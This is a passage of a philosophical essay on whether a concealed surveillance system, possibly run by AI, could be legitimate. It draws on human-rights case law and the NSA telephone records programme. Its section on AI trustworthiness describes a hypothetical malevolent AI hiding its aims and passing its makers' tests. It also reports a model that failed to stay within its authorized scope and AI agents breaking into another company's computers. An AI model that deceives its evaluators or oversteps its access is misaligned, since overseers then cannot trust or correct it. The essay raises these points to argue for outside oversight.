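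The consequentialist can accept this and argue that the watcher doesn't need authority. A passer-by who tackles a gunman isn't claiming the right to rule him. If the watcher is more like a rescuer than a government, it needs only a good enough reason for each intervention, and theories about the right to rule don't apply.

This is probably the most promising defence of a concealed watcher, and it works for a single case. If an AI noticed somebody about to release a lethal pathogen, stopping him could hardly be wrong merely because nobody had elected the AI. But a passer-by who stops a gunman reacts to one threat and then explains himself to the police. The watcher inspects billions of people who have done nothing and decides how much risk is too much, and as it goes on doing so for decades, it at some point becomes their government.

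Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's 2006 article "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" sets a modest standard, because few international bodies could meet the one people apply to democratic states. An institution should respect the least controversial human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives, and broadly live up to its stated aims and procedures. Democratic states should continue to consent to it. It should also be open enough for outsiders to check how it performs and argue about what it should do.

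A concealed watcher might respect human rights and do more good than any available alternative, but no outsider could confirm it. It has no stated aims to be judged by, and no state could give or withdraw consent. Buchanan and Keohane think judgments of legitimacy help people decide together which institutions to support. A consequentialist can therefore object that the watcher doesn't need anyone's support, and so doesn't need their approval. But most people would want to check such an institution first, because it can ignore their approval.

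Scholars regularly present Kant's principle of publicity as the source of the idea that transparency makes global governance more legitimate, a use of the principle that Novak (2025) examines in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*. Kant's test is weaker than Buchanan and Keohane's, because an institution could pass it by acting on principles that it could announce, even if it never published a document.

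### What the law allows

The law professor Neil Richards argued in "The Dangers of Surveillance" (2013) that secret surveillance and total surveillance are both illegitimate. By secret surveillance he means programmes whose existence the public doesn't know about, which excludes an ordinary wiretap under a published law. On his view, the concealed watcher would be illegitimate because it is both secret and total, and the freedom tag would be illegitimate because it is total.

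Richards is most worried about the surveillance of what people read, think and say to one another. *Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply in the *Harvard Law Review*'s online forum, argues that this focus is too narrow, because courts would have to decide which activities are intellectual, and in a crisis they would probably protect very few of them. It isn't obvious, for instance, whether a video-game message board or the route someone takes to a library would count as intellectual.

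One of the reply's examples is Virtual Alabama, a database that Google built for the state's homeland security department. It combined three-dimensional images of the state with traffic cameras, live video and the locations of police cars, and the state's 1,500 public schools planned to connect their cameras. Most of what such a system records is dull, but the reply maintains that the harm comes from the broad, indiscriminate and continuous recording, whatever it captures.

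If that is right, a watcher that forbids only mass murder is less modest than it seems, because the narrow ban limits what it does to people but not what it learns about them. The reply recommends regulating the technology itself, which would be impossible if its existence were secret. It recommends this partly because American courts couldn't handle 300 million separate lawsuits, and it mentions an independent board of experts as one possible regulator.

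Judges at the European Court of Human Rights have been more willing to accept secrecy. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open letters and tap telephones without always telling the targets afterwards. The lawyers couldn't show that anyone had tapped their own phones. The US Supreme Court later turned away the plaintiffs in *Clapper* for much the same reason, but the European judges let the lawyers proceed because secrecy could otherwise deprive people of a right without their ever finding out.

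The court ruled against the lawyers. It accepted that democracies need some secret surveillance against spies and terrorists, but warned that such surveillance could destroy democracy "on the ground of defending it". It upheld the German law because the law limited surveillance. The authorities needed factual grounds for suspecting somebody of planning or committing a serious offence, and other methods had to be hopeless or much harder. Orders expired after three months unless officials renewed them, a parliamentary board and an independent commission supervised the system, and the authorities had to inform targets later if they could do so without defeating the purpose of the surveillance. The law didn't permit general exploratory surveillance, which a concealed watcher would carry out constantly.

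*Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned something closer to mass monitoring. Campaigners and journalists brought the case after Snowden revealed that British intelligence was intercepting communications in bulk. The court's Grand Chamber held that states may run such programmes in principle, but found that the British one violated the right to privacy. A government minister, rather than someone independent of the government, had approved the warrants. The warrant applications hadn't described the kinds of search terms that analysts would use, and analysts hadn't needed prior internal approval to search for a particular person.

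The court has also explained that, for the rules to be public, people should be able to learn from published law in what circumstances the state may intercept their messages. They needn't be able to predict when it will do so, since they could then avoid interception. This is close to the distinction between the date of a police raid and the principle behind it.

These rulings don't settle the moral question, and the court has never had to consider a weapon that could kill a billion people. A government facing one might invoke Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets states suspend some rights, including privacy, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. But Article 15 also requires the state to tell the Council of Europe's Secretary General what measures it has taken and why, so even the emergency exception doesn't provide for a system that nobody outside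 the government knows about.

The European cases are evidence that surveillance can work without being a deep secret. Germany and Britain have intercepted communications under published laws for decades, and their intelligence services evidently still think it worth doing. But catching some terrorists is much easier than missing no more than one attack in a million, so the cases don't show that an open system would be good enough for a severe Type-1 vulnerability.

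### Voting for a hidden guardian

People could vote to have a guardian and also vote not to know much about it, an arrangement between the open system and the concealed watcher. This might resolve a conflict that the political theorist Dennis Thompson describes in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Democracies need some policies that would fail if everybody knew about them, but citizens can't hold officials to account for what they don't know. Thompson concludes that a government may keep a policy secret only if people have openly debated and justified the decision to keep it secret.

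Suppose the world's adults approve a guardian with secret methods. They know that it exists, that it forbids only mass murder, and what it may do to a suspect, but not which sensors it uses or what it looks for. Many people already accept this kind of secrecy from their police on a smaller scale, and the arrangement meets Thompson's condition.

It also keeps most of the practical advantages of secrecy, since the guardian can still hide the recipe and keep attackers uncertain. The guardian does lose the advantage of people behaving as if unobserved, because everybody would know they might be watched. It also gives up the power to govern people who would have rejected the whole idea, which was the reason for concealment that did worst on Luban's test.

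In a harder case, voters approve the guardian but agree not to be told whether it has been switched on. Governments already refuse to confirm or deny some things. When journalists asked about the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA had used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such "Glomar responses" are compatible with Kant's test if people can openly discuss the grounds for giving them and there are procedural checks on their use.

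A patient in a blind drug trial consents to something similar. She agrees not to know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo, and her consent is valid. But she knows what both treatments are, their main risks and when the trial will end, and someone keeps a record of which one she received. Voters could consent in the same way to an activation they weren't told about, if they knew what the guardian would be allowed to do once it was active. If they approved "whatever is necessary", that would be like agreeing to any treatment, for an unlimited time, from a doctor they had never met.

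MacIntosh would allow officials more freedom. He thinks secret laws can get their legitimacy from public rules that create institutions with the power to act in secret, even if the public would repeal the laws on learning about them. Voters might want this because they could foresee losing their nerve. Ulysses made a similar arrangement when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The crew were right to refuse when he begged them to untie him.

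The comparison with Ulysses supports some advance authorizations better than others. Ulysses knew he would be tied up and what he was asking the crew to do. A constitution that lets a president act in secret to defend the country doesn't show that its voters foresaw an AI in every phone. The more surprising a secret program is, the less plausible it is that an old, general permission covers it.

Ulysses also tied up only himself. If 70 per cent of the world's adults voted for the guardian, about 1.7 billion would be under it against their will. Democracies impose laws on unwilling minorities all the time, and these dissenters could at least campaign to repeal a permission that everyone knew about. But after roughly 15 years, around half the people alive would have been too young to vote or not yet born, since half the world's population is younger than about 31.

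The voters could deal with this by making the permission expire after, say, ten years unless a new vote renewed it. A guardian that people could never vote to remove would have their authority for a few years at most. After that, it would rule mainly over people who had never agreed to it.

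## Whether the safeguards survive concealment

A defender of the concealed watcher could give up the claim to legitimacy and rely on results alone. If the watcher saves a billion lives and harms hardly anyone, its lack of a right to rule may seem a small fault. But a practical argument against concealment starts from the defender's own standard:

1. The system is justified only if it averts more harm than it risks.
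2. It can do that only with safeguards against abuse and error.
3. Those safeguards work only if people outside the system know about it and can stop it.
4. A concealed watcher has no such outsiders.
5. Results therefore don't justify a concealed watcher.

The second premise has an exception. If extinction is four times as bad as permanent tyranny, as in one of the earlier comparisons, the system could be worth building even if it were almost four times as likely to cause tyranny as to prevent extinction. But anyone who relies on this exception needs good reason to believe that the risk of tyranny is below that limit, and it's hard to see how they could have one if nobody can check the system.

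### What happens to each safeguard

Bostrom designed his safeguards for a system that everybody knows about. Hiding the system weakens some of them much more than others, and how much depends on who shares the secret. The builders might tell nobody, or they might tell a sealed oversight body of, say, 15 judges, scientists and legislators, who can inspect everything and order a shutdown but are forbidden to tell anyone else.

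| Safeguard | Only the builders know | A sealed body also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Permission from several parties | Fails | Weakens |
| Oversight of officers | Weakens | Weakens |
| Redaction of faces and names | Survives while the builders want it | Survives |
| Narrow list of forbidden acts | Fails | Weakens |
| Review by 100 random citizens | Fails | Fails |

Engineers could still divide a key among five people in a secret system, but the builders would have chosen all five. A keyholder who refuses permission in an open system can resign and explain why, or go to court, but in a concealed one her only threat is to expose the whole project, which gives her colleagues a motive to get rid of her. Members of a sealed body would be more independent, at least at first, but that independence may not outlast the original members if whoever controls the system picks their successors.

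Replacing members also spreads the secret. If the 15 members serve five-year terms and live another 30 years afterwards, about 105 current and former members know it at any time. Under Grimes's model, at most 125 people can know a secret if it is to last a century, and that number has to include the builders too.

Oversight of officers partly works in secret. Software can record everything an officer does even if the public doesn't know he exists, so it could still catch one who spied on his former wife. But nobody would catch the people at the top, and complaints would no longer be an easy way to learn about mistakes. Someone wearing an open freedom tag can complain about a baseless call, but someone who doesn't know he is under surveillance will blame the delivery company for a missing parcel. If an AI does all the watching, there are no officers to oversee, and the only oversight left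 is whatever checks the AI runs on itself.

Redaction survives concealment best because software can blur faces equally well in secret. But the builders could switch it off without anyone noticing. A sealed body could guard against this by feeding staged recordings into the system and checking the output.

The narrow list of forbidden acts depends much more on publicity. If an open police force starts arresting people for something that isn't on the list, the people arrested and their lawyers find out. If a concealed watcher makes a parcel go missing, the loss looks the same whether the recipient was planning a massacre or a labor strike. The list was also justified by the claim that a very large majority opposes the acts on it, and the builders can't ask that majority about an addition. A sealed body could review the list, but its members might accept one reasonable extension after another,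 especially if they spend their days reading about foiled massacres.

Bostrom's idea of sending each suspicious clip to 100 random citizens would expose a secret system within hours, because 800,000 alarms a day would mean 80 million viewings a day.

### The telephone records programme

For seven years the NSA ran a programme that resembled a hidden system with a sealed oversight body. It collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, but not what people said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret, first approved the programme on 24 May 2006 and had to reapprove it about every 90 days. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, many judges did so, dozens of times in all. *USA Today* had reported on an earlier version in 2006, but hardly anyone outside the government knew how the programme worked.

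The judges tried to protect innocent people by letting analysts search the archive only with a telephone number they reasonably suspected was linked to particular terrorist groups. In December 2008 the NSA told the court that the records were "vital" to its counterterrorism mission, and that a bulk archive was the "only effective means" of continuously tracking people who were disguising their communications.

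Three months later, Judge Reggie Walton wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) that the NSA's computers had compared incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts every day since the programme began. In January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935, about 11 per cent, had passed the court's test. Yet the agency had told the court in August 2006, and in similar words in every later report, that it applied the test before adding a foreign number to the list.

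The false description apparently began with an inaccurate draft. An agency lawyer asked his colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the error, and later reports repeated it. The agency also said that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. The U.S. government (2009) conceded that the descriptions were inaccurate and that the court's order hadn't authorized it to use the alert list in this way.

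In another violation, over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the archive without realizing it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked. The NSA gave its analysts more training and changed the software to make them confirm that they wanted access. Two analysts then ran searches with another 280 unchecked numbers. Walton also mentioned a case before another judge that is relevant to redaction. A filter meant to keep the NSA from collecting too much had not worked since the agency activated a collection site on 30 July 2008, and the agency did not discover this until January 2009.

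Walton found that the court's safeguards had "never functioned effectively" and that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether it was obeying them. He barred analysts from searching the archive without the court's approval in each case, except to counter an imminent threat to someone's life. But he let the collection continue, partly because the government had repeatedly said it was vital, though he doubted this. After nearly three years, the government could point to 275 reports to the FBI and three new preliminary investigations, and he told it to explain why these results justified keeping so much information about Americans.

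This episode gives some support to the case for the sealed body. The government reported its own violations, and the judge took them seriously and restricted the programme. But the court learned of the alert list problem only through that report, which came after more than two and a half years and about ten renewals. In September 2009, after a full review of the system, the NSA told the court of more mishandled data (Homan and Kincaid, 2014).

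People outside this circle could judge the programme only after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Walton's order became public that September, according to the ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* (2013). Congress had set up the independent Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2007 to review counterterrorism measures, but the board had no members from the end of January 2008 until August 2012, so it missed the whole crisis. A week after the first newspaper article on Snowden's disclosures, 13 senators asked the board to investigate. Its members received classified briefings and watched the NSA demonstrate the programme, according to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

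The board concluded that the programme lacked "a viable legal foundation" and had shown only limited value. Dice's *White House Rejects Agency's Slam of NSA Snooping* (2014) quotes the board's statement that it had not identified "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the records had made a real difference. Julian Sanchez reports in Cato Unbound that the programme had been the "catalyst" for only one investigation, into money sent to the Somali group Al-Shabaab. The board thought the FBI could have found that suspect without the programme. According to Free Government Information, the board recommended that the government end the programme, though two of the five members dissented.

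The programme also shows how a narrow list can widen without any change to its wording. The law let the FBI obtain records "relevant to an investigation", and the court had secretly accepted that this could cover records of nearly everybody's calls. One of the people who wrote the law was outraged when he found out. Defenders of the programme argued that Congress had approved this reading by renewing the law. The board rejected that argument because it would undermine the public's ability to "know what the law is" and hold their representatives accountable (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

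Two appeals courts later agreed that the programme was unlawful. In May 2015 judges in New York ruled that the law had never authorized it. The plaintiffs could sue because the leaked documents showed that their own telephone company was handing over its records, the kind of proof that the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had lacked two years earlier. In 2020 judges in California upheld the convictions of the men in the Al-Shabaab case, but added that the classified evidence did not support any impression from officials' public statements that the records had been important to the case.

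Congress had by then banned bulk collection and replaced it with a narrower programme. The NSA eventually abandoned that programme too, after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and data problems, according to a later report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

Secret programmes can be useful. The same board next examined the programme that included PRISM and found that it had produced valuable intelligence. Officials had made similar claims for both programmes, and the public could not tell which claim was true until someone independent had examined them and was free to report.

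### A defence of secret programmes

Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution is much less worried. In Cato Unbound's *Legal Safeguards, Not Disarmament*, he observes that the police have a battering ram and that he can't see whether they are using it to raid his house while he sits typing. He is confident that they aren't, because the law forbids it and other officials enforce that law. He trusts the NSA for the same reasons. Governments have many dangerous powers, such as the power to carry out air strikes, and he thinks people should argue about the rules for using them instead of treating the power itself as the threat.

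In the same exchange, the law professor Carrie Cordero argues that getting round the NSA's safeguards would take either a large conspiracy or massive incompetence by elected officials. She also points to the agency's very low rate of self-reported violations.

Wittes is right that a capability isn't an abuse. But Wittes's confidence in the police surely rests partly on the fact that a householder knows about a raid and can hire a lawyer to challenge it. The problem with the alert list arose without a conspiracy, because several people failed to correct one inaccurate draft. A self-reported rate also leaves out whatever the agency hasn't noticed, such as searches by analysts who didn't know they were searching.

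Wittes acknowledges that people disagree about how well judges and legislators can oversee a programme in secret. He is also defending an agency that is publicly known and operates under laws passed by Congress. If his defence succeeds, it supports secret methods under public rules, perhaps supervised by a sealed body, but not a watcher that only its builders know about.

It is uncertain how much any of this reveals about an AI. An AI could log every search accurately, and it wouldn't forget its training or misread a colleague's draft. Engineers could also run copies of it through millions of staged cases, which nobody can do with an intelligence agency. But many of the NSA's failures came from automated systems that their owners didn't understand, and a powerful AI would be harder to understand than a telephone database. Walton refused to accept "the mere introduction of technological remedies"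 as proof that the agency had solved its problems. The case shows that secret oversight can fail for years without anyone intending it to. It can't establish how often such oversight fails, because it involves only one agency and the public knows about it only because somebody leaked it.

### An AI that needs no check

The most serious challenge to the third premise is that outside checks exist because people are ignorant, selfish and easily frightened. If an AI had none of these flaws, and were reliably benevolent and much wiser than any committee, outsiders would do harm whenever they overruled it. A committee that wrongly blocked even one intervention in 1,000 might let through the attack that ended civilization.

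This is a good argument against making the AI ask permission for each intervention. Outsiders could interfere far less by reviewing its decisions afterwards and keeping the power to shut the whole system down. But if the AI really were perfectly trustworthy, even that power would be a small danger with no benefit, so the third premise is false for such an AI. However, somebody would have to know that the AI was perfectly trustworthy before relying on this exception.

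A malevolent AI that wanted the job would behave exactly like a benevolent one until it got the job. Suppose its makers are 90 per cent confident that their AI is benevolent, that a benevolent AI always passes their tests, and that a malevolent one usually recognizes a test and passes 95 per cent of the time. If the AI passes, their confidence should rise only to about 90.5 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, they would need tests that a malevolent AI passed at most about 9 per cent of the time, and a more intelligent AI would probably be better at spotting tests.

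Present systems don't inspire that sort of confidence. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The tests caught the problem, which is encouraging, and the model is far from the imagined superintelligence. But the makers of a watcher should worry most about an unsafe model that passes its tests. If the system were run openly, other people would have years to notice the mistake, but if it were concealed, only the people who had misjudged it would be in a position to notice.

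Even if the AI did exactly what its makers wanted, they would have to decide whether a government preparing for war counts as planning a mass killing, and how many innocent deaths are acceptable for each attack prevented. A team that settled such questions in 1900 would have relied on views about race and empire that few people now share, and an AI that preserved those views would be a disaster. The makers could instead tell the AI to work out what humanity would want on reflection, which might be better. But they would still have chosen that instruction and the method for interpreting it, and nobody else could object to the result.

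The watcher's mistakes would also go unreported. If it ruined a stranger's experiment, it would record a prevented attack even if the stranger had only been making soap. In an open system, the soap-maker could report the mistake. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, warned that "in secrecy error undetected will flourish and subvert". The science-fiction writer David Brin quotes him in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*.

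A superintelligence might be much better than any critic at finding its own factual errors, but it would be less likely to find mistakes in its values, because it would judge them by those same values. Today's AI developers benefit when outsiders tell them about problems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of the company Hugging Face. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

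Researchers may one day learn to verify an AI's aims by examining its internal workings. If they published reliable methods, the builders of a concealed watcher could apply them in private, and the case for trusting it would be much stronger, although the builders would still be checking their own work. Until such methods exist, the argument from trustworthiness shows only that a concealed watcher might turn out well, which is far from a good reason to switch it on.

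### Delay, expiry and watching the watchers

To limit how long the secrecy lasts, the builders could promise to publish the system's records after, say, 25 years. Officials who expected historians to read their files might be more careful. But an official who was 50 at the time would be 75 when the files came out, and any apology would come too late for people the watcher had killed by mistake. Publication would also end the concealment permanently, because people would ask what had replaced the old system. Delayed disclosure therefore suits a short emergency much better than a permanent vulnerability.

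Later officials could also break the promise to publish the records. To prevent this, the builders could lock the records with a mathematical puzzle that takes years of computing to solve. The timing of such locks is imprecise. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest set a puzzle he expected to take about 35 years, and a programmer solved it in 2019 after three and a half years of computing. The lock also wouldn't stop a dishonest watcher from falsifying the records before sealing them.

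Expiry dates have a similar weakness. The telephone programme expired about every 90 days, and the judges kept renewing it based on the same false description. An expiry date helps only if the people deciding on renewal have their own sources of information and somebody would notice if the system kept running past the date. Under full concealment, nobody would notice. A sealed body could require hardware that shuts down unless its members act, but with 22 attempted attacks a day, even a day's gap could be fatal, so the members would be under great pressure to renew before checking whether they should.

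In "The Challenge of an Open Society", a chapter of his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, Brin proposes a more radical remedy. He imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can view any camera, including those in police headquarters and the camera control room, so an officer who arrests a shoplifter knows that strangers may be watching how she does it. Brin adds that people in the first city might believe official statements that the cameras had gone when the authorities had only made them smaller, in which case the police would be watching in secret.

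He thinks cameras will spread whatever anyone does, so people can only choose who controls them. He calls criticism the only known cure for error, and notes that leaders hate hearing it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, replies that mutual openness does little for the weaker side. A police officer who demands someone's identification can use it to search databases or put the person on a watchlist. Reading the officer's badge gives the person no comparable power. Schneier adds that it would make no sense for a patient told to undress to ask the doctor to undress first. He thinks information is worth more to those who already have power, so forced openness generally helps liberty when applied to governments and harms it when applied to ordinary people.

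Schneier does want cameras pointed at the police. He cites Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested over a shooting in New York, who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective was charged with perjury.

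Brin answers that free societies have always dealt with unequal power by setting elites against one another, such as regulators against companies, and by letting ordinary people pool their influence in campaign groups. He also suspects that the powerful would decide who counts as powerful enough to deserve scrutiny. Both writers want citizens to be able to watch the authorities, but they disagree about whether citizens should also be open to view. On freedom tags, Schneier has the better argument, because an officer can do far more with a view of a citizen's bedroom than the citizen can do with a view of the control room.

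Brin's second city would also be dangerous in a world of easy nukes, because anyone watching the right camera could learn to build a bomb. A safer version would let people see how many alarms the system raised, what it did to suspects and how often it was wrong, but would keep everyone's recordings closed so that the recipe stayed secret. Even this would be useless unless people had some means of acting on what they saw, such as the power to switch the system off, because a system that could stop any act on earth could also stop their attempts to resist it.
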